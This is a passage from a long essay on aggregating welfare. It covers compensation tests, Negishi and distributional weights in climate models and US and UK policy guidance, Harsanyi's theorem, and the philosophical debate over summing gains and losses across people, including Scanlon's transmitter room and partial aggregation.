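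Sen, whom Stanton quotes, concluded that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if the winners actually compensate the losers, because we can then judge the outcome directly. If they don't, it is unclear why the possibility of compensation should make the policy an improvement.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes the test as an artifice for separating efficiency from distribution, and recalls that the economist Anthony Atkinson called such devices "avoidance strategies". The strategy doesn't really work, because adding up dollars still involves a judgement about how to compare people. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) pointed out in *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance to agencies on assessing regulations, that every method of adding up net benefits uses weights, and that the traditional method's weights treat a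 dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

### Weights that keep incomes as they are

Climate economists have built the same judgement into models that are supposed to maximise welfare. These models choose how much to cut emissions, and they assume diminishing marginal utility. If a model has several regions, maximising the plain sum of welfare therefore means moving income from rich regions to poor ones until they are equal. Many modellers prevent this with *Negishi weights*, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Stanton describes the procedure:

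1. Run the model without weights, and without any trade or transfers between regions, to find how much each region consumes in each period.
2. Give each region a weight for each period equal to the inverse of its marginal utility.
3. Multiply each region's utility by its weight and run the model again.

With log utility, the marginal utility of consumption *c* is 1/c, so the weight is *c*. If a rich region consumes 50,000 per person and a poor one consumes 5,000, an extra dollar per person adds 50,000 × 1/50,000 = 1 to the total in the rich region and 5,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in the poor one. Transfers from rich to poor can therefore no longer raise the total. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's article, describes this as multiplying the effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth before adding up.

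For small changes within a period, weighting welfare this way gives the same answer as adding up money. In the two-person example, multiplying the welfare changes by income turns +0.0030 and −0.0202 back into roughly +300 and −200.

The weights also act like the differences in efficiency discussed earlier. The model divides goods as if people in the rich region got ten times as much welfare from the same proportional increase in consumption. Edgeworth at least tried to argue that privileged people had a greater capacity for happiness, whereas here people in the rich region get a larger weight only because they are already richer.

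Negishi himself used the weights to prove that a market equilibrium exists, and to find it from what each person owns at the start. To find it, one guesses the weights, checks how far each person's spending is from their budget, adjusts the weights and repeats. Used this way, the weights describe what a market does with a given distribution of wealth, without assuming that the distribution is good. Alan Manne, an economist who helped develop the climate model MERGE, described them as each region's "dollar voting rights".

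### Stanton's criticism and the modellers' defence

Stanton's main objection is that the models apply diminishing marginal utility across time but not across regions. In the models, future people are richer, so a dollar of climate damage to them counts for less than a dollar spent on cutting emissions today. With log utility and growth of 2% a year, a dollar counts for only about a seventh as much after a century, before any discounting of welfare itself. But a dollar counts equally for two people alive today, even if one is ten times as rich as the other.

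This is hard to defend if the models are meant to show which policy is best for human welfare. A modeller who only wanted to describe an efficient market could defend it more easily, but couldn't then present the result as a welfare optimum. Stanton also complains that technical papers refer to equalising "the shadow price of capital", so most people who use the results don't know the weights are there.

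Economists have studied these weights much less than the discount rate. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, finds this surprising, because the discount rate also weights welfare and is well known to greatly affect the recommended carbon price.

Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, accepted that large flows of capital to poor regions "would greatly improve social welfare", but they used the weights because climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Zili Yang and William Nordhaus had a more technical reason. Their model, RICE, had no ordinary channel for moving capital between regions, so equal weights would have sent huge sums through the small channel meant for sharing technology.

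Stanton replies that global redistribution is clearly possible, since rich countries already give aid and forgive debts. The models' optimal policies also often include emissions cuts that today's technology can't achieve, so it seems arbitrary to rule out only redistribution as unrealistic.

Even if redistribution were impossible, that would not justify the weights. As Equitable Growth points out, the best policy would still count everyone's utility equally. A modeller can do this and still rule out transfers. Suppose no money can move between the two regions, and an emissions cut would cost the rich region 300 per person and save the poor region 200 per person in damage. With Negishi weights, the cut counts as a net loss. With equal weights, it is clearly worth making, because people in the rich region lose about 0.006 in welfare and people in the poor region gain about 0.041.

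Yang and Nordhaus still have a point, because equal weights in the model would also justify a cut that cost the rich region 1,500 per person to save the poor region the same 200. Both regions would prefer that the rich one skip the cut and send 500 in cash. The cut is wasteful if the rich region would really send the cash, but otherwise it may be the best help the poor region can get.

Stanton suggests publishing results both with and without Negishi weights. That seems the least modellers should do, since readers can then see how much of the recommended policy is due to the climate and how much to the decision to leave the distribution of income unchanged.

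### Weights that correct for income

*Distributional weights* work in the opposite direction. They multiply each person's gain or loss in money by:

(reference income / person's income)^η

The reference income is usually the national median, and η again measures how quickly marginal utility falls. If η is 0, everyone's weight is 1, so we simply add up money. If η is 1, the weights match log utility. The table gives the weights for an η of 1 and for the two values that the British and American governments have chosen.

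| Income compared with the median | η = 1 | η = 1.3 (UK) | η = 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Half | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Changing the reference income multiplies every weight by the same number, so it cannot change whether a project raises or lowers welfare, but changing η can. In the example with gains of 300 and losses of 200, the project lowers welfare whenever η is above about 0.18, so people who disagree a good deal about how fast marginal utility falls can still agree that the project is harmful overall.

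The formula depends only on income, so Sen's disabled person would get the same weight as anyone else with that income. It also corrects only for money doing more for the poor, and doesn't give extra weight to the welfare of badly off people.

Applying the weights requires knowing who ultimately gains and loses, which can be difficult. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the example of a rule that makes producers cut their carbon emissions. The producers pay at first, but they may pass the cost on to workers through lower wages and to customers through higher prices.

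### Official use in Britain and the United States

British departments must follow the UK government's *Green Book* when they propose significant public spending. Under the current edition, updated in February 2026, analysts may use distributional weights with η at 1.3, a figure based on a review of international evidence. They first adjust household incomes for household size and make-up, and they must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. Where redistribution is an aim, or the effects on different groups are highly significant, they should also estimate how those groups' welfare would change.

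Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new edition as a "stronger steer" towards weighting where it is relevant. But weighting remains optional in most cases, and ministers do not have to choose the option with the highest weighted total.

The United States went further for a short time. In November 2023 OMB revised Circular A-4, which dated from 2003, and allowed agencies to treat a weighted estimate as their main one. Agencies still had to publish the traditional estimate, and they could not treat the weighted one as their main estimate if it was less informative about welfare. OMB set η at 1.4.

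OMB exempted reductions in the risk of death from the income weights. Agencies value these reductions using the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Richer people will generally pay more, so strictly following willingness to pay would value their lives more highly. American agencies have long used the same figure for everyone. OMB argued that this already amounts to weighting by income, and that applying the weights as well would count income twice. The argument is exactly right only if willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the marginal utility of income falls.

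According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. At the end of that January, in an executive order on deregulation, the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. A companion circular on federal spending programmes, which used the same weights, lasted until April, when OMB's director issued *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), replacing it with the 1992 version.

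Cordes, writing in February 2026, describes the return to the 2003 circular and thinks it still gives useful guidance. But the same executive order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one, and the repeals must save more than the new rule costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test for new rules with a comparison of costs and savings. If so, a new rule's benefits to anyone, rich or poor, now matter less than they did under either circular.

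### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Cordes was one of OMB's eight peer reviewers for the 2023 draft and opposed the weights. He thought a single weighted figure would hide whether a rule was efficient, and that analysts should show separately who gains and who loses, as they already do for tax policy. Elected politicians could then decide how much the distribution matters. He also doubted the evidence for the weights. Even if extra income means less to a person as they get richer, he argued, it doesn't follow that it means less to a rich person than to a different, poorer one.

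The second doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to the unweighted sum. Someone who thinks we cannot compare how much a dollar is worth to different people has no reason to assume it is worth the same to all of them.

There is also an economic argument for separating the two tasks. A government can choose the projects that produce the most money and share it out through taxes and benefits, which may leave everyone better off than choosing projects that produce less because they help the poor. The same argument supports sending cash to the poor region instead of making an expensive cut in emissions. Taxes discourage work, but so would a general policy of favouring projects for people with low incomes, because people would benefit less from it if they earned more.

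The argument works if the taxes and benefits actually follow. Governments seldom compensate the people who lose from a project, and a poor person who loses 200 is no better off because someone could have compensated them. The Equitable Growth paper *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use weights and that this would overcome a bias against people with low incomes.

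The separation also fails if officials judge taxes and benefits, too, by adding up dollars. A transfer from rich to poor gives as much as it takes, so its unweighted sum is zero, and any administrative cost makes it negative. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) excerpts an article by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want the White House to stop requiring benefit-cost analysis for rules on taxes and benefits.

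Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test sometimes hope that, over many projects, nearly everyone will end up better off without compensation. That might happen if the losses fell on different people each time, but they may keep falling on the same people, and the flood defence would go to the rich district every time. Suppose the same two people face twenty projects like the one in the example. The richer person's income rises from 100,000 to 106,000 and the poorer person's falls from 10,000 to 6,000. Every project passes the test by the same margin of 100, although each one hurts the poorer person more than the last. If the Negishi weights were then recalculated from these incomes, the poorer person's share of the total weight would fall from 9.1% to 5.4%.

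## Whether gains to some people can make up for losses to others

A utilitarian would reject the twenty projects in that example because they lower total welfare. But a utilitarian would accept twenty projects that all hurt the same poor person if the richer person gained more welfare than the poor one lost. The classical utilitarians said little about why one person's gain should make up for another's loss. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify adding up welfare in particular, and little more in Mill. The economist John Harsanyi gave the most powerful arguments for adding in papers of 1953 and 1955.

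### Choosing without knowing who you will be

If a poor person recommends a division of income that favours the poor, we can't tell whether they have set their own interests aside. If they don't know whether they will be rich or poor, they have no way to favour themselves. Harsanyi's 1953 argument builds on this idea. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its mature version, which goes roughly as follows:

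1. An observer compares societies as if they had an equal chance of being each of the *n* people in them, with that person's tastes as well as that person's position.
2. When the observer compares being Ann in one society with being Ann in another, Ann's own preferences settle the matter.
3. The observer's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone who obeys them chooses as if they multiplied the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picked the gamble with the largest sum.

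The observer then values a society at:

W = (1/n)(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

This is average utility, which ranks societies in the same order as total utility when *n* is fixed.

A and B, from the discussion of unequal efficiency, share 100 units of goods. A gets welfare of 2√*c* from *c* units, and B gets √*c*.

| Division (A / B) | A's welfare | B's welfare | Expected welfare with an even chance of being either |
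|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 17.89 | 4.47 | 11.18 |
| 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 10.61 |
| 20 / 80 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 8.94 |

The observer chooses 80/20 and accepts the risk of being B. Rawls imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but thought people there would make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to welfare, that rule selects 20/80. Rawls objected to the equal probabilities, to expected utility theory, and to using probabilities at all to represent this kind of ignorance.

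Rawls's rule is extremely cautious, since under it no gain to A, however large, could justify even the slightest loss to the worst off. But equal probabilities are also hard to defend. Mongin and Pivato point out that if observers may use their own probabilities, each will give people different weights, and we have no reason to follow one observer rather than another. They add that it is unclear who is choosing, because an observer who sets aside all their own preferences no longer seems to be anyone in particular.

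### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument avoids these problems because nobody has to imagine being somebody else. It concerns *prospects*, which are gambles that give each possible outcome some probability, and it has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between prospects obey expected utility theory.
- The preferences of society, or of whoever judges on its behalf, obey it too.
- The Pareto principle applies to prospects. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well.

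Harsanyi showed that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here *b* is a constant and all the weights *aᵢ* are positive.

A two-person example is enough to show why. Let (2, 0) stand for an outcome in which the first person has utility 2 and the second has 0. Let society's utility be 0 for (0, 0), a₁ for (1, 0) and a₂ for (0, 1).

1. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 0) gives the first person an expected utility of 1 and the second person 0. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and (1, 0) for certain, and by the Pareto principle so is society.
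2. Since society obeys expected utility theory, it values this toss at half of what it assigns to (2, 0). So (2, 0) must be worth 2a₁. By the same reasoning, (0, 2) is worth 2a₂.
3. A toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each person an expected utility of 1. Everyone is indifferent between this toss and (1, 1) for certain, so (1, 1) is worth half of 2a₁ plus half of 2a₂, which is a₁ + a₂.

Using other probabilities extends the result to every other pair of utilities. If the two people count equally, society must rank (2, 0) as exactly as good as (1, 1). Ben West uses much the same example in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* (2020).

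A society that clearly prefers (1, 1) because it is more equal might choose it over a coin toss between (2.1, 0) and (0, 2.1), although each person expects 1.05 from the toss and would prefer the toss. The theorem shows that if a society has consistent preferences and cares about equality of utility, it must sometimes overrule everyone in it.

West describes the conclusion as total utilitarianism. Several commenters on West's post pointed out that the theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't help us choose between the total and average views. Harsanyi himself preferred the average view.

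The theorem also does not determine the weights. Even Negishi weights satisfy its premises if they stay fixed, because they are positive. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. Equal weights require a further premise about impartiality and some way to compare utility between people.

The Pareto principle also becomes more doubtful when people disagree about the facts. Suppose A and B each have a welfare of 5 and could hold a contest that would leave the winner with 8 and the loser with 0. Each is 75% sure of winning, so each expects 6 and wants to go ahead. The Pareto principle implies that they should hold the contest, but total welfare will fall from 10 to 8 whoever wins.

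Mongin and Pivato explain that the conflict is general. If two people want different things but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, Harsanyi's premises can all hold only if both people assign the same probabilities to everything. Limiting the Pareto principle to cases in which people agree about the odds seems sensible, since the contest attracts A and B only because at least one of them is wrong. The theorem would then apply to lotteries and roulette wheels but not to most political decisions.

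### Tossing a coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued against Harsanyi's second premise, that society's preferences obey expected utility theory. In his example, a government has one indivisible unit of a good, and two identical people, A and B, want it equally. The government could give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If giving it to A, (1, 0), is as good as giving it to B, (0, 1), and each outcome is worth 1, then under expected utility theory the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. That is the same as giving the good to A, though most people would think the toss fairer.

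A utilitarian can easily explain some of the appeal of tossing a coin. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recalls the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The trial judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because nothing else guards against partiality and oppression. This reason depends on the risk that someone will abuse the power to choose, but in Diamond's example the toss seems fairer even if the government has no bias.

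Harsanyi answered in 1975 that nature has already held a lottery by distributing talents and luck. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery". Few people think reassigning everyone's genes at random would be an improvement. A second objection is that if A wins the toss, the government again faces a choice between giving A the good and tossing a coin, so it seems to have the same reason to toss again.

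Epstein and Segal reply that A and B no longer have equal claims, because B has had a fair chance and lost. They develop a family of welfare functions that favour the toss. One simple example multiplies the two people's expected utilities, so giving the good to A scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

A planner who uses such a rule must remember the past, as one of their examples shows. One unit of health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and there are two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 to them and the second is worth 1. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, this plan would leave the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, and the product would be 24. If the planner applies the rule afresh at that point, it will give both units of money to the loser, because that raises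 the product to 10 × 3 = 30. But under that policy each person would have expected only 6.5, so before the toss both preferred the original plan.

Epstein and Segal solve this by changing the welfare function after the toss to account for the chance the loser had. This makes their view consistent, but it raises the question of which past chances count. They deliberately leave open when a society should start keeping track of these chances, and the answer to Harsanyi's question about the natural lottery depends on when it starts.

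Another reply is that losing without having had a chance is itself bad for B. The result is then worse if A is simply given the good than if A wins it in a toss, so society can prefer the toss and still obey expected utility theory. This reply seems right about many real cases, since people resent being passed over. But it saves the theorem only if we include facts about fairness in our description of how well B's life goes, which is a drawback.

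Even if Diamond is right, one person still ends up with everything after the toss, so the outcome is no more equal. A preference for lotteries would stop the job programme in the earlier example from favouring A merely because it helped A first, but it would do little for someone who loses a single draw with very high stakes.

### Whether the theorem is about welfare

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, doubted that Harsanyi had proved anything about welfare. Suppose someone would rather have $500 for certain than an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must then rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. But they may prefer the certain $500 only because they dislike risk, so it doesn't follow that the first $500 does them more good than the second.

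The difference matters for equality. Suppose we have an independent measure of welfare, and everyone is cautious about their own life, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Harsanyi's premises can all hold, but an equally weighted sum of these utilities ranks welfare levels of (10, 10) for two people above (19, 2), by 6.32 to 5.77, although the second pair has the higher total welfare. On this reading, a follower of Harsanyi need not maximise total welfare.

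Harsanyi seems never to have accepted that people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their welfare were different quantities. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation", saying that Sen would use these utilities to evaluate policies but refuse to call them welfare. Sen had already explained, in an imaginary dialogue of 1976, that his own welfare numbers came from introspection, as he presumed Harsanyi's did.

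Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". On her account, when Bentham and Mill wrote about happiness, their words did not pick out an exact scale. They could say that one life was better than another, but nothing in their usage settled whether one improvement was twice as large as another or only one and a half times as large. Harsanyi proposed a scale and showed that the overall good is a sum on that scale, and in her view there was no more precise version of utilitarianism that he could have missed.

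Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. Sen's argument shows only that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility might not measure welfare. Economists have since found further axioms that would make it do so, and we have to judge each set on its merits.

If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's sum may be more favourable to badly off people than utilitarians usually suppose. The more cautious people are about disasters in their own lives, the more weight the sum gives to a disaster that happens to someone. But enough small gains can still outweigh any loss, provided people would accept a tiny risk of that loss to get one such gain.

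### Treating many people as one

A person can sensibly have a tooth drilled today to avoid worse pain next year. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, and so fail to "take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons* objection.

The charge that utilitarians treat society as one big individual is only partly fair as an account of how they argue. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't do this. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem doesn't, since it starts with separate people who want different things. His 1953 argument comes closer, because a single observer weighs everyone's lives as possible lives of their own.

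Nozick made the objection more definite. The patient who suffers in the dentist's chair gets the benefit later, but a person we sacrifice for others gets nothing in return, and his life is "the only life he has". So gains can make up for losses within a life, where the person who loses is compensated, but not between lives.

Chappell and Meissner answer that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. Almost everyone also accepts some losses without compensation. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer give the example of taxing people with high incomes to help people in need. Rawls's own theory would often require such sacrifices from the rich. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks uncompensated losses are always wrong. It does not justify every such loss, and it is least convincing in Sen's example, where the person who loses is already badly off.

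Utilitarians might add that everyone would have agreed in advance to a rule that maximised their expected welfare. But Sen's disabled person never had the chance to agree in advance. They know they are B, and don't get the 17.89 units of welfare that made the gamble attractive to Harsanyi's observer.

Thomas Nagel started from the same concern but drew a more radical conclusion, that we should look at each possible result from each person's point of view and choose the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. This gives absolute priority to the worst off, regardless of how many people are affected. Chappell and Meissner object that, taken literally, such a rule would require us to give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth instead of preventing a nuclear war that would start after that person had died.

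Another complaint is that utilitarians treat people as *fungible*, meaning replaceable without regret. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antidote for one of two poisoned people. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever person she saves, and feels as indifferent as someone choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Her attitude is wrong, but they argue that a utilitarian can instead value each person's welfare separately and feel torn between them. Similarly, someone who loves paintings might use one to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and still regret losing that particular painting.

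This convincingly describes what a utilitarian may feel, but the utilitarian will still act the same way. B has little reason to care whether the planner who cuts B's share feels regret. Killing and replacing people raises the further problem of whether a new person's welfare can make up for the loss of an existing person.

Norcross (2009) divides the separateness objection into two claims. One is that we can't add up different people's good and bad experiences to judge how good an outcome is, which Norcross considers untenable. The other is that we shouldn't decide what to do by such sums. Norcross thinks this second claim depends on moral distinctions that nearly all consequentialists already reject, so it poses no special threat to them. In *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, Hirose (2013) argues that none of several interpretations of the objection can justify rejecting aggregation.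 Both may well be right that the separateness of people does not by itself settle whether we can sum gains and losses, but the case against summing is more persuasive when it starts from particular examples.

### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon gave the most famous example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has been hurt in a television station's transmitter room and will be in severe pain for an hour unless someone helps. Helping him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a football match that a great many people are enjoying.

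Suppose the pain would lower Jones's welfare by 100 units, and the interruption would lower the welfare of each of a million viewers by 0.001. The viewers' losses would total 1,000 units, so maximising welfare means leaving Jones in pain. Most people think the station should help Jones however many viewers there are.

Chappell and Meissner suspect that this intuition comes partly from our inability to grasp large numbers, since we react in much the same way to a million viewers and a billion. That is a good reason to distrust the intuition when it is supposed to hold "however many" viewers there are. But many of us would still help Jones if there were only 200,000 viewers, even though the总 total would be 200 for them against 100 for him. We can picture 200,000 people, who would fit into a few large stadiums, so difficulty with huge numbers can't be the whole explanation.

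Parfit explained the intuition differently, suggesting that a benefit to Jones may count for more because Jones is much worse off than the viewers. With a million viewers, we should help Jones if each unit of Jones's welfare counts for more than ten times as much as a unit of theirs. Parfit preferred this to a ban on summing because of cases in which the small benefits go to badly off people. It would surely be better to give a million children with cancer five more years of life each than to give one adult fifty more years, but someone who looked only at the largest individual benefit would help the adult. However, extra weight doesn't fully capture the intuition about Jones. A billion viewers would require a weight of more than 10,000, and for any finite weight, a large enough audience would still outweigh Jones.

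In 1997 Norcross defended summing with a step-by-step argument. It seems plausible that, for any harm, a slightly smaller harm to enough people would be worse. Three people each losing 50 would be worse than Jones's pain of 100, nine people each losing 25 would be worse still, and so on. After 17 steps, about 129 million people each lose less than 0.001. If each situation is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive (if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z), then these tiny losses are together worse than Jones's pain.

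To reject the conclusion, we have to find a step that fails or deny that "worse than" is transitive. A few philosophers do deny this, but most find the denial very hard to accept. It is also hard to say which step fails, since each is much like the last. Norcross also argued that we already accept such trade-offs in practice. Lower speed limits would save lives, but we keep higher ones largely for many people's convenience.

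Another of Parfit's arguments concerns repeated choices. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, we could apply this principle once for each person, and everyone would gain a year. If we instead gave everyone else the extra minute each time, everyone would gain two years.

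The same thing can happen in the transmitter room. Suppose 1,000,001 people each have Jones's accident once. If the station interrupts the match to help every time, each person avoids a pain of 100 but suffers a million interruptions at 0.001 each. Those add up to 1,000, so everyone would be better off if the station never helped anyone.

Harsanyi's premises lead to the same conclusion even for a single accident, as long as nobody knows who will have it. Each person faces about a one in a million chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 0.0001. Under a rule of interrupting the match, each person's expected loss would be almost 0.001. Everyone would therefore prefer the station to keep broadcasting, so the Pareto principle implies that it should do so rather than help Jones.

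Chappell and Meissner extend Parfit's argument to single choices. They say that giving everyone one more minute has the same value each time, whether we do it once or a million times. So if it is the better choice on average over the whole series, it must be the better choice each time.

But the series differs from the single case in a way that matters to Nozick, because over the whole series the same people have the accidents and enjoy the matches, so each person's gains make up for their own losses. Before a single accident, everyone has a good chance of being a viewer. Once Jones is lying in the transmitter room, Jones has neither that chance nor any gains to make up for the loss. Someone who thinks the distribution of gains and losses matters can therefore refuse to treat the single choice as just one of the million in the series. But they must then admit that they think the station should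 adopt a rule in advance and yet want it to break that rule when the accident happens.

### Adding up only comparable claims

Many people believe both that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, and that we should save one life rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle intended to explain both judgements. Philosophers call views of this kind *partial* or *limited aggregation*. As Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out, Voorhoeve's version works like this:

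- Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
- A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
- We should satisfy the largest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

For simplicity, suppose that a claim's strength depends only on the size of the gain, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. The viewers' claims are a hundred thousand times weaker than Jones's, so they don't count, and we should help Jones however many viewers there are. But the claims of eleven people who would each suffer a pain of 10 do count, and together they outweigh Jones's by 110 to 100.

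Defenders of the view give different reasons for ignoring small claims. Voorhoeve asks what people may reasonably prefer from their own point of view, and holds that nobody may prefer saving their own finger to saving a stranger's life. Frances Kamm holds that even considering the finger would be disrespectful to the dying person. When claims are equally strong, Kamm balances them one against one, and the side with claims left over wins. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm 2005) examines what balancing and tie-breaking mean in different cases. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) argues that we can justify partial aggregation to each individual and make numbers matter without directly counting them.

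The view can rank options in a cycle. Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses a scale on which saving one person from death counts as much as saving four people from losing a limb or eight from losing a finger. Lost limbs are relevant when the competing claim is a death, but lost fingers are not. Saving five limbs therefore outweighs saving one life, and saving eleven fingers outweighs saving five limbs, but saving one life outweighs saving any number of fingers. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems such cycles create.

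Partial aggregationists can also use the cycle to answer Norcross. They can accept every small step in the argument and still help Jones, because they think whether a claim matters depends on which other claims it is weighed against. This answer is coherent, but it means that when we must choose which of three groups to help, there may be no stable ranking of the three.

Joe Horton's objection, which Hart discusses at length, comes from combining choices. With Hart's scale, partial aggregation gives these results:

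| Choice | Whom to save |
|---|---|
| One life or five limbs | The limbs |
| 100 people from paraplegia or 1,000 fingers | The fingers |
| One life or 1,000 fingers | The life |
| 100 people from paraplegia or five limbs | The people facing paraplegia |

Suppose we must save either the life and the 100 people facing paraplegia, or the five limbs and the 1,000 fingers. The top two rows of the table favour the limbs and fingers, and the bottom two favour the life and the people facing paraplegia. Whichever we choose, we will have combined two losing groups into a winning one.

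Hart thinks partial aggregationists can accept this, but not a different problem that Horton raised. In a choice between saving one life and saving 1,000 fingers, they save the life. But if 100 cases of paraplegia are added to the side of the life and only five lost limbs to the side of the fingers, some versions of the view imply that we should switch to the side of the fingers, because the limbs outweigh the life and the fingers outweigh the paraplegia. This happens even though the side of the life has gained more claims, and more serious ones. Hart calls this consequence "terrible". His remedy is to match each claim with the relevant competing claim closest to it in strength. The limbs are then matched with the paraplegia, which outweighs them, so nothing outweighs the life and the fingers stay irrelevant.

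Horton argues that accepting the switch in the combined case would make our duties depend on absurd details. In Horton's example, each of the choices in the top two rows has its own pair of buttons. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you make two separate choices and save the limbs and the fingers. If your arms were slightly longer, you could press two buttons together, and it would become permissible to save the life and the people facing paraplegia. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant. In the combined case, saving the limbs prevents you from saving the people facing paraplegia. In the button example, the two choices don't affect each other, so they are separate however you press the buttons.

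The reply deals with the buttons, but Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, went on to argue from cases involving risk that no partial view is adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, showed that similar arguments apply without risk. Wu concludes that the underlying conflict is between partial aggregation and certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and thinks we should reject those principles. Mann, in *The relevance view*, also defends the partial view, against Tomlin's charge that it violates plausible consistency requirements.

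### One large loss for many small gains

Suppose a government can give a million better-off people 0.001 each by imposing a loss of 100 on one badly off person. This is harder to justify than failing to rescue Jones, because the government would be causing the loss, which many people think makes an important difference. The views above imply the following about this case.

| View | Impose the loss? | What would change the answer |
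|---|---|---|
| Adding up welfare equally | Yes, by 1,000 to 100 | Fewer than 100,000 people gaining |
| Harsanyi's theorem, with the weights left open | Depends on the weights | The loser's weight being more, or less, than ten times each gainer's |
| Extra weight for the worse off | Depends on the extra weight | Enough additional people gaining |
| Nagel's rule | No | No number of equally small gains |
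| Nozick's objection | No | The person's consent |
| Partial aggregation | No | Larger individual gains, such as 10 each for eleven people |

Governments rarely face such a choice only once. Suppose there are 100,000 of these projects, each taking 100 from a different person and giving 0.001 to each of the same million people. A partial aggregationist who judges the projects one at a time must reject them all, because gains of 0.001 are never relevant to a loss of 100. But together the projects give each of the million people 100, as much as each loser loses. Their claims are then relevant and far more numerous, so the same partial aggregationist should accept the whole package. Partial aggregationists would therefore have to say how many projects make up one decision before they could say what governments may do to the 100,000 people who lose.

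## Killing, replacing or not saving unhappy people

The people who lose in those projects stay in the population, so their losses still count against the total. Killing someone also changes how many people there are, so the total and average views can have different implications. Which unhappy people are at risk depends on what we add up or average.

### Averages that favour killing

Critics of the average view often object that killing anyone less happy than average would raise the average. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) pointed out that there are several average views and that the objection applies to only some of them.

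Suppose ten people would each live for 80 years. Nine have 1,000 units of welfare a year and the tenth has 900, which is still a wonderful life, since the best anyone has today on Hurka's scale is 10. Now suppose that someone painlessly kills the tenth person at 40.

| What we maximise | Tenth person lives to 80 | Tenth person dies at 40 | Stop having children if future lives will be good but less happy than past ones? |
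|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 792,000 | 756,000 | No |
| Average welfare of whole lives | 79,200 | 75,600 | Yes |
| Sum of each year's average | 79,200 | 79,600 | No |
| Average, over lives, of welfare per year lived | 990 | 990 | Yes |
| Average of each year's average | 990 | 995 | Yes |

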